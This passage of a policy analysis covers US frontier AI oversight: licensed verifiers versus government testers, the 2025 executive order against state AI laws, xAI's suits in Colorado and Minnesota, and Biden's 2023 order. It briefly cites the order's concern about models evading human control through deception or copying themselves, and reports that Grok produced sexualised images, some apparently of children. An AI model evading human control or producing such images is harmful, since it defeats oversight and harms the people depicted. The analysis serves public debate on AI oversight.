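Hung also favours conditional preemption, with federal baselines and waivers for states that want different rules. Waivers would at least produce a clear answer in each case, but a state can lose its waiver when a new administration takes office. More than a dozen states adopted California's stricter programmes for clean cars and trucks, and Alvarez notes that those programmes recently lost the support of a federal waiver. Congress would therefore have to write the grounds for granting and withdrawing waivers into the law.

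## Who should test the models: government staff or licensed private verifiers

Most designs for an oversight body call for large developers to write a safety framework, but they differ on who should check it and test the models. California leaves both jobs to the developer. Illinois requires a private auditor, and the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would add a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for the biggest companies. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 would have had the Energy Department test models.

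### Four ways to check a developer

| Arrangement | Who does the work | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-testing | The developer | What the company says it found | California's SB 53 |
| Compliance audit | A private auditor | Whether the company followed its own framework | Illinois's SB 315 |
| Adequacy assessment | A licensed IVO | Whether the company's safeguards are good enough | FRONTIER Act, July version |
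| Government test | Public staff | What the model can do in the government's own tests | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |

Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that scores above 80 percent on a test of its ability to help make biological weapons, and reports that its new model scored 60 percent. A compliance auditor can confirm that staff ran the test and recorded the result correctly. An independent verification organization (IVO) can object that the limit is too high or the test too easy. A government laboratory can write a harder test, perhaps using classified knowledge, and find that the model is more dangerous than the company thought.

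### Why two states dropped audits and one kept them

State bills since 2024 have differed on whether to require third-party audits. California's SB 1047 would have required them, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Legislators dropped the requirement from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Illinois kept its requirement but delayed it until 2028.

Lobbying seems to explain these differences better than evidence does. Industry pressure weakened the California and New York bills, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the lobbying against the Illinois bill. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, included yearly independent audits. Illinois also acted last, when companies already expected to meet its other requirements in California and New York, so the audit was the main new requirement.

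No state had yet carried out a compulsory audit of a frontier developer, so neither the legislators who dropped the clause nor Illinois had results from such audits to cite.

### How the July bill's verifiers would work

Under the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, IVOs would have both verified that large developers complied with the law and assessed whether their safeguards were adequate, according to DLA Piper. CAISI's director would have licensed the IVOs. The July bill gives the compliance audits to separate auditors, who need no licence.

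Only very large developers must hire an IVO. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, supports the bill but objects that a company counts as very large only if it passes both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion before earning anything would need neither an IVO nor a compliance auditor. King would apply the requirements to any company that passes either threshold.

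An applicant for a verifier's license would send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The plan would also explain how the applicant would recommend fixes and check that the developer made them. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

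To limit conflicts of interest, the Under Secretary's rules would require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for industry ties. The U.S. House text is stricter about compliance auditors, with the same bans on financial ties and result-based pay as Illinois. It has no such express bans for IVOs, so the Under Secretary would have to add them.

A very large developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer may impose security rules only if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report must describe any serious limit on its access. A compliance auditor, as in Illinois, has weaker access because the developer can restrict copying.

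If an IVO finishes an assessment on 1 June, it must send the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has until 15 June to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommended fixes, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. By 1 July the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report. If officials think the developer has redacted too much, they can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

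The IVO must report at least every six months. It must also send a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many independent verification organisations (IVOs) existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* links this requirement to lessons from finance. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, when there might be few IVOs to study.

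### What a verifier would have to decide

Under the bill, IVOs must weigh a model's benefits as well as its dangers. They judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which the bill defines as safeguards good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Suppose an IVO values a model's benefits at $50 billion and estimates a 1 percent chance that the model will help cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on this simple calculation the risk is acceptable. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected damage is $100 billion and the risk is unacceptable. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

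The Under Secretary could narrow the gap by setting minimum requirements for assessments. Without them, a developer could look for an IVO that tended to make optimistic estimates.

### The case for private verifiers

Private verifiers could grow faster than a government office because developers would pay them and they could offer salaries closer to the industry's. King expects the scheme to attract insurance specialists, staff from AI safety institutes and former engineers from AI companies. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In their "regulatory markets," government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them.

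Competition among IVOs could be useful because the science of testing is immature. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that Congress cannot just pay CAISI to run the necessary tests because "the tests don't exist yet." Researchers do not know how much testing is enough to call a model safe. Several IVOs trying different methods might find good ones sooner than a single agency would. The article adds that the best independent work comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. The July bill would give a licensed IVO a legal right to access once a developer hired it.

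Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, also sees outside evaluation as a fast way to build capacity after the White House's improvised measures of summer 2026. Rep. Lori Trahan's office included his comments in *What They're Saying*, a collection of statements from supporters of the bill. The collection also quotes AVERI, which wants the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

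An IVO would have a strong reason to be careful, because the Under Secretary's rules would have to provide for revoking its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would encourage IVOs to report problems, though some might protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

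### Verifiers depend on the companies they judge

King argues that developers will avoid independent verification organisations (IVOs) with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer in a hurry might also avoid one with a reputation for strictness. IVOs competing for customers have reason to work quickly and cheaply, but competition gives them reason to be rigorous only if customers want rigour or the government requires it.

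The small number of customers makes this worse. If three IVOs shared five developers, each would have one or two clients, and losing one could cost an IVO half or all of its income. The government would also hesitate to revoke one IVO's licence if the other two had no spare staff, since a developer might then have no verifier.

The July bill adds to the problem by protecting IVOs from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue the licensed IVO that had assessed the model only if its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be liable. The licence would therefore be almost the only means of making verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes," an idea praised by Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes private verifiers.

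One catastrophe could bankrupt any IVO, so without the immunity few firms might enter the market and insurers might refuse to cover them. A cap on damages would keep some financial pressure on IVOs without exposing them to unlimited claims.

Financial auditing shows how the problem can develop. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and created a public board to inspect audit firms. The July bill's licensing scheme serves a similar purpose, but AI verifiers have no equivalent of the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts.

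Better evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

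The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assignment alone achieved, and measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI model. Even so, it suggests that Congress should have the government assign IVOs and pay them from a fund that developers pay into. This would preserve the main advantages of private verifiers, higher pay and a variety of methods, though IVOs would have less reason to compete on price. A guaranteed right of access would matter more under this system, because a company might be less willing to cooperate with a verifier it had not chosen.

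### The case for government testers

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would start with government testers because "an independent private assurance market does not yet exist." As a healthy market developed, officials could hand work over to approved private firms, but the government would always keep the authority to act if those firms failed. Starting with government testers would also avoid the July bill's long wait for the first IVO assessments.

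Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also questions whether private firms are necessary. The federal government uses accredited private assessors to check the security of cloud services, which makes sense because there are too many services for officials to examine. But there are only about five frontier laboratories, as Khan points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Government staff might start sooner, would not depend on fees from the companies they examined, and could work more easily with classified information about weapons.

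A rough calculation supports this. Suppose five developers each release four frontier models a year, and testing each model takes ten people six weeks. That adds up to 1,200 weeks of work a year, or about 26 full-time staff. CAISI's current budget could pay for that many people, but not for all their computing or CAISI's other duties as well. Monitoring the five companies' daily use of unreleased models would take far more people.

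Government staff qualified to test models would be difficult to hire. Khan expects an agency with a budget of $100 million a year to run short of experts before computing power, because running a model for a test costs much less than training it. Special hiring rules can speed up recruitment, but they don't raise pay to industry levels. Because many recruits would come from frontier laboratories and might return to them, Khan recommends conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods before officials take industry jobs. Government staff are more independent than paid IVOs, but these ties to industry mean they are not completely independent.

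Officials could also work inside the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners in AI laboratories, modelled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It cites the Pentagon, which already stations staff in weapons factories to watch the work. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California proposals from November 2026 also include independent laboratory monitors. An on-site examiner might have noticed the configuration mistake behind Anthropic's break-ins.

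### A compulsory test that cannot stop a release

OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI evaluation mandatory for the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but developers could decline them, and the agency could not block a model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI proposes introducing the requirement only once CAISI has enough staff and expertise.

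Khan calls automatic permission after a missed deadline a central weakness because models would be more likely to go untested when the testers were busiest. If three developers submitted models in the same month and CAISI could test only one in time, the other two could go on sale untested. Khan suggests a limited extension instead.

The blueprint would still give the public useful information, because a developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain its response. That could embarrass a careless company and help people sue it after an accident. The blueprint also avoids giving one government office control over every release. But publicity and lawsuits are poor protection against a catastrophe. Anthropic's proposal, which came eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. That is a better design for the few most dangerous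 abilities, if companies can appeal.

Even the power to block a release is not enough if the government relies on the company's own work. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX this way. Two crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators blamed excessive delegation to Boeing, among other causes. An AI regulator that approved models based on tests their developers designed could make the same mistake.

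By early December 2026, the main bills in Congress were moving towards a larger role for government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. Schiff's bill goes furthest by requiring approval before every release of an advanced model.

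The two approaches can work together. Government staff are better suited to testing whether a model can help build weapons, because they have the classified information and there are few models to test. Following a company's daily work takes more people, and licensed verifiers are better placed to provide them, as long as the government chooses the verifiers.

### What would settle the matter

A blind trial could compare the options directly. Researchers would prepare copies of a model, some with a hidden dangerous ability, and give them to government staff, IVOs chosen by developers and IVOs assigned by the government. The testers would not know which copies were part of the trial. The trial would measure how many hidden dangers each group found, how many false alarms it raised and how long it took.

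If IVOs chosen by developers found as many dangers as assigned IVOs, the objection that they depend on the developers who choose them would be much weaker. If government staff did as well as both groups in the same time, there would be little reason to create a private market for these tests. If government staff did much worse, the higher salaries that private verifiers can pay would justify the risk to independence.

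Ordinary assessments could also give Congress evidence about whether verifiers are lenient. The July bill lets the Under Secretary order a second assessment to check an IVO's findings. If second assessments by other verifiers repeatedly found dangers that the first IVO had missed, the government would have grounds to suspect leniency. The audits under the White House Accord and in Illinois will provide less evidence of leniency because they mainly check compliance.

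## Whether a president can override state AI laws without Congress

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but he can direct federal agencies to act against it. President Trump did so on 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium. His Executive Order 14365 directs agencies to sue states, make some federal funding depend on states' AI laws, and consider federal standards that might override those laws. The Justice Department then sided with xAI in cases against Colorado and Minnesota. Neither trial court ruled that the state's law was invalid.

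### Why an order is not enough

Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and the laws of the United States take precedence over state law. A federal regulation can also displace state law, but only because Congress gave an agency the power to issue it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let a president displace state law without authority from Congress. President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to follow an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners, and the Court held that it did not bind Texas.

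The president's best counter-argument is based on foreign policy. In 2003 the Supreme Court set aside a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments. The White House calls AI a race with foreign adversaries, so it could argue that state laws interfere with its diplomacy. But the order doesn't cite any agreement with another country that SB 53 or the RAISE Act would disrupt.

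The White House's executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says the administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state laws stay in force until a court blocks them or Congress preempts them. A company that California sued under SB 53 could not cite the order as a defense.

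### The order's tools

Most of the order's deadlines fell on 11 March 2026. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), only the Justice Department met its deadline.

| Tool | Legal authority the order cites | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | No specific statute | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | A statute on federal telecommunications policy | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished in June |
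| Conditions on broadband grants | The statute behind the grants | 11 March 2026 | No notice by June |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a reporting standard | None | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Deadline not yet running in June |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | The federal ban on deceptive business practices | 11 March 2026 | Deadline missed |

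The Task Force has the most direct route, because a judge can order a state to stop enforcing a law. The Attorney General's memo creating it, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gives it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. To win, the Justice Department has to show that a law violates the Constitution or a federal statute or regulation, because a conflict with the president's policy is not enough. In 2012 the department won most of a case against Arizona's immigration law, but it could rely on detailed federal immigration statutes, and Congress has passed nothing similar on frontier models.

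In November 2026 the department created another AI task force. It will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and deal with the White House's AI task force (Dille, 2026). It is unclear whether the new group will take over any of the lawsuits against states.

The Commerce Department's list has no legal force, and calling a state law onerous does not invalidate it. The list could still affect laws on frontier models, because the order tells Commerce to include laws that may force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are mainly disclosure laws. Two of the other tools also depend on the list. The broadband notice must include penalties for the listed states, and the FCC's 90-day period begins only when Commerce publishes the list. Commerce missed its deadline for publishing it, which delayed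 both.

The grant conditions involve the most money. The broadband programme is worth $42.45 billion, of which about $21 billion was going to network construction, according to S&P Global. The order would make states with listed laws ineligible for the remaining "non-deployment" money. If that $21 billion or so were split equally among the 56 states and territories, each would get about $380 million, though the real shares vary widely.

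The main objection is that Congress, not the president, sets the conditions on federal grants. The Supreme Court lets Congress attach conditions if they are clear, relate to the purpose of the money and do not amount to coercion. In 1987 it allowed Congress to withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Congress never told states that accepting broadband money would limit their AI laws. The order requires the Commerce Department to explain how conflicting AI rules threaten broadband networks, in an attempt to tie the condition to the purpose of the money, but an agency's explanation cannot substitute for a condition set by Congress.

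The order also directs every agency to consider placing conditions on its discretionary grants. A state that already had an AI law could qualify without repealing it by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

The FCC lacks clear authority over AI development, as Sehgal told Vermont's legislators. That matters because a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the commission cannot preempt state rules where it has no power to regulate. In that case, the commission had repealed its own rules on equal treatment of internet traffic and tried to stop states from adopting theirs.

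The FTC's part rests on the theory that if a state required a model to give false answers, a company that obeyed would deceive its customers, which federal law prohibits. The company could not comply with both laws, so the federal one would prevail. That reasoning would work against a law that did require falsehoods, but it does not apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither requires a model to change its answers. An FTC policy statement would not settle the matter either, since the Supreme Court held in 2009 that judges need not defer to an agency's mere opinion that federal law preempts a state's.

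In July the administration issued a proposal against state AI laws it considered ideological. This may have been the FTC's overdue statement or a draft of it. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

### Colorado: a pause without a ruling

Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems was the only state law that the order criticised specifically. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argued that the law:

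- violated free speech by forcing xAI to make its Grok model reflect the state's views;
- regulated business outside Colorado;
- left important terms too vague;
- permitted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Of these issues, it raised only equal protection. It argued that companies would have to consider race and sex to even out their systems' results, and that the exemption for diversity openly allowed unequal treatment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

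The department left out the claim that Colorado was regulating interstate commerce, although the order had listed that ground first. Procedure may be part of the reason, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join an equal-protection case that the Attorney General certifies as important. The judge admitted the department on that basis the same day. This route would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not deal with race, sex or discrimination.

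On 27 April, at the request of both sides, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law or investigating violations. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. It lasts until 14 days after the court rules on an injunction that xAI had not yet requested. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI does not have to request the injunction until 28 days after the state finishes writing rules for the law.

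Governor Polis signed the lighter replacement on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The civil liberties group EPIC thought the change might leave the court with little or nothing to decide. In mid-November the case was still undecided. If the court has not ruled by January, the new law could take effect before Colorado's attorney general can enforce it.

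### Minnesota: a defeat on timing

Minnesota's case concerned a ban on AI tools that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. Legislators passed the ban by 197 votes to 1, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

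xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and argued only that it violated the First Amendment. The court refused an emergency order on 31 July. In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without becoming a party, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused a longer injunction as well, and xAI filed notice that it would appeal to the Eighth Circuit.

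Frank's main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months after the ban became law, which he thought "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm." According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he also found that the public interest favoured the state, but he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim. The ruling was a defeat for the Justice Department, as Klasfeld (2026) noted in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, but it barely addresses how far states may regulate AI.

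The department's choice of case was odd because Minnesota defended its law partly as protection against images of child sexual abuse, and the same order directed the White House not to ask Congress to preempt state laws that protect children. That exception covers only the proposal to Congress, so it did not stop the department from opposing Minnesota's law.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The order's most general argument is that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over that commerce, and courts have long inferred that states may not discriminate against it or burden it unduly, even where Congress has passed no law. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause. If courts struck down state frontier AI laws under it, the administration would not need a federal statute to override them.

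xAI's Colorado complaint sets out the argument in detail. The law applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever that person was. Suppose a Coloradan visits a clinic in another state, and the clinic uses Grok to help make a medical decision. xAI could be liable under Colorado law, although it built the model in California and the clinic used it outside Colorado.

A similar argument could be made against New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act requires a California company to write a safety framework for models it may train in Tennessee or Texas. The argument is weaker against California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have their headquarters, because a state has an obvious interest in the companies based there.

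The Supreme Court considered such effects in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban mainly affected farmers elsewhere. Producers said it would raise their costs by about 9 percent and change how they raised pigs for the whole country. The Court ruled against them, five to four.

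All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it has large effects in other states. This weakens the argument that New York may not regulate a model because people everywhere use it. California lost the earlier pig-meat case that Bullock discusses because Congress had passed a meat inspection law that expressly preempted the state's law.

xAI tries to get around *Ross* with a footnote in the opinion. The footnote distinguishes laws that directly regulate transactions outside the state by people "with no connection to the State." But xAI's own complaint says that Grok has many registered users in Colorado and that its customers include Colorado businesses. Every large frontier developer also sells to people in California, New York and Illinois. The footnote might protect a company from a law that governed a sale between two Texans, but it is much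 harder to apply to a company that does business in the state that regulates it.

A challenger would do better with the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under that test, a law that treats local and outside companies alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Six justices in *Ross* preserved the test, and four of them would have let the pork producers try to prove their case.

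AI developers have one argument about cost that the farmers lacked. A farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens and send only that pork to California, but a developer cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. Courts might therefore find that a state law on training methods imposes an excessive burden. SB 1047's ban on risky releases would have been less vulnerable to this argument, since a company could in principle have withheld a model from California alone.

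Existing frontier laws impose much smaller burdens, because a company can publish a framework and report incidents without changing its model. Their claimed benefit, preventing deaths and serious damage, is a traditional responsibility of state government. Challengers could reply that this benefit is speculative because no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe. But for them to win, a court would have to conclude that the burden of publishing and reporting on companies with over $500 million in revenue clearly outweighs a reduction in the risk of mass casualties, which seems unlikely after *Ross*. The balance could change if New York adopted technical rules that applied to training, or if two states imposed requirements that no single model could meet.

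### Has anyone challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act?

xAI has sued over state AI laws in Colorado, Minnesota and California, but none of those suits targets SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It is unclear whether any other company has challenged either law in court.

The closest case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech and would expose its trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law, The American Bazaar reported, and California's Department of Justice said it would continue to defend it.

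Free speech challenges are probably a greater danger to state frontier AI laws than Commerce Clause challenges. xAI argued that Colorado could not make it publish its methods for measuring bias, because judges are more tolerant of compulsory disclosure when the information is purely factual and uncontroversial. A company could make the same argument against SB 53, which requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Incident reports are safer from this argument because they record facts, such as the date a model's weights were stolen, while risk assessments contain contested predictions, such as the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. California could reply that SB 53 lets companies choose their own methods and conclusions, whereas Colorado's law imposed its own definition of discrimination.

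A company that asked for an emergency injunction against SB 53 would also have to explain why it had waited. By early December 2026 the law had been in force for 11 months, a much longer delay than the one that hurt xAI in Minnesota. The company could still seek a final ruling without an injunction. The RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, but Hochul signed its amendments in March, so a late challenge to it might meet the same objection. If California's November suit against OpenAI relies on SB 53, OpenAI could argue in its defence that the law is unconstitutional.

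### What the pressure achieved

Colorado had wanted to change its AI law long before Trump signed the order, though its retreat looks like the order's biggest success. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the law in May 2024. A year later he and Attorney General Phil Weiser asked legislators to delay it, and in August 2025 Weiser called it "really problematic." EPIC noted that Polis had even supported the ten-year federal moratorium. He published the outline of a lighter law in March 2026, before xAI sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

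The new law came out of a group of technology companies, business groups, unions and progressive organisations that Polis brought together in late 2025, according to ArcaMax. Its sponsor called it a bill "that nobody's happy with, but everyone can live with." That history suggests Colorado would probably have weakened its earlier law anyway.

Federal pressure may have affected the details of Colorado's overhaul. The final text dropped the diversity provision that the Justice Department had attacked, as Bloomberg Government's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reported. But that provision was an exception to the duty to prevent discrimination, and Polis's March outline had already removed much of that duty. The agreed pause in enforcement is easier to attribute to the lawsuit, although xAI might have obtained it without the department's help.

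Elsewhere, the order did not stop states from enacting AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in December 2025, Minnesota passed its ban in May 2026 and Pritzker signed SB 315 in July. In the first half of 2026, 29 states enacted AI laws. Tech Policy Press (2026) suggests that federal efforts may have reduced the number of states passing such laws without greatly reducing the total number of laws.

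That pattern would make sense if the order mainly discouraged legislators who were already hesitant. A state with few technical staff and hundreds of millions of dollars in broadband money at stake has good reason to wait, even if the legal basis for withholding the money is weak. California and New York have less to fear, since they can afford long court cases and their governors gain politically from opposing Trump. But election calendars, industry lobbying and the expectation of a federal law could also explain why fewer states acted. Comparing how similar bills fared in states with a lot of unspent broadband money and states with little would help show whether the threat made a difference.

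## Whether executive orders last: Biden's 2023 order and its successors

President Trump's December 2025 order will bind federal agencies only until a president revokes it, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. Biden signed that order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023, and it lasted less than fifteen months. Its compulsory reporting on frontier models ended when it was revoked. But the government's AI testing institute survived under a new name, and three states have since written the order's compute threshold into law.

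### What the order required of developers

Most of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) dealt with subjects such as workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The duties for frontier developers were in section 4.2, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." This meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was good at tasks that seriously threaten security, or could easily be modified to become so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

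Companies had to report:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

Until Commerce set its own technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report it.

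The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests, a guide to the risks of generative AI, and advice on developing models securely. Until the guidelines were ready, companies had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, hacking, attempts to influence events and a model's ability to copy itself, so a company that had run none would have had no results to report. Section 4.2 also did not give officials the power to stop a release.

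### Why critics called the legal basis a stretch

The reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to secure supplies for the military. Section 705 lets the president collect information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administer the act. Biden wanted regular reports with no end date, but officials had mostly used this power for one-off surveys of defence industries, including a 1994 survey of AI, according to Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*.

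The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, criticised Biden for basing AI testing and reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation argued that the act was for emergencies and should not be used in peacetime for purposes unrelated to defence production. President George H. W. Bush had raised a similar concern in 1992, saying that collecting industrial data under section 705 of the act in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers.

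Bullock thought this was a reasonable policy objection but a weak legal one. The act does not limit section 705 to single surveys, and Congress has widened the act's definition of national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had also used the act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis.

Bullock has the better argument on the wording of the act. But section 705 covers only information. It would be much harder to read it as a power to make a company fix or withhold a model, so even a complete victory in court would have left Biden with only a reporting system.

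Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent selected companies a first survey in January 2024. On 11 September it published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule that would have made the reports regular. Companies would have reported every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The bureau would then have sent them questions on any relevant topic, and they would have had 30 days to answer. Companies that broke the rule could have faced civil or criminal penalties.

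Frontier developers did not oppose the reporting requirement. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly and for more time to answer questions. OpenAI asked the bureau to keep to standardised questions about national security. Only a company subject to the rule could easily have sued, so a court challenge looked unlikely. The bureau never finished the rule, and no court had to decide whether the act allowed it.

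### What people predicted

In July 2024, while California legislators were debating SB 1047, the Republicans promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI innovation" (quoted by Software Improvement Group, a software company). The promise strengthened the case for state laws, because a president cannot revoke a state statute. If the federal reporting system had been secure from repeal, opponents could have argued more convincingly that California was duplicating it.

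The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), published the same month, warned that policies made by executive order may be less likely than others to survive a change of president. It gave the example of a rule on what federal contractors must tell workers about joining unions. The elder Bush introduced the rule in 1992, and the next three presidents, each from the other party than his predecessor, reversed the existing policy within weeks of taking office: Clinton in 1993, the younger Bush in 2001 and Obama in 2009.

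Bullock's October 2024 forecast was partly right. He judged the legal risk well, but the election mattered more. He wrote that mandatory reporting was "here to stay" unless the next administration scrapped the proposed rule, but he also thought the bureau would probably put some version of it into effect soon.

### The revocation and the unfinished rules

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), a law firm's alert, noted that lawyers had expected this for months. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) condemned Biden's "radical practices" in general terms and listed the actions Trump was cancelling. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* put the total at 78, with the AI order at number 59.

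Revoking an order cancels the president's instruction, but it does not automatically undo the actions agencies have already taken under it. Trump addressed those actions three days after revoking Biden's order, in Executive Order 14179 (text reproduced by CustomsMobile). He told officials to review them all and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with a new policy of American "dominance" in AI. He also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

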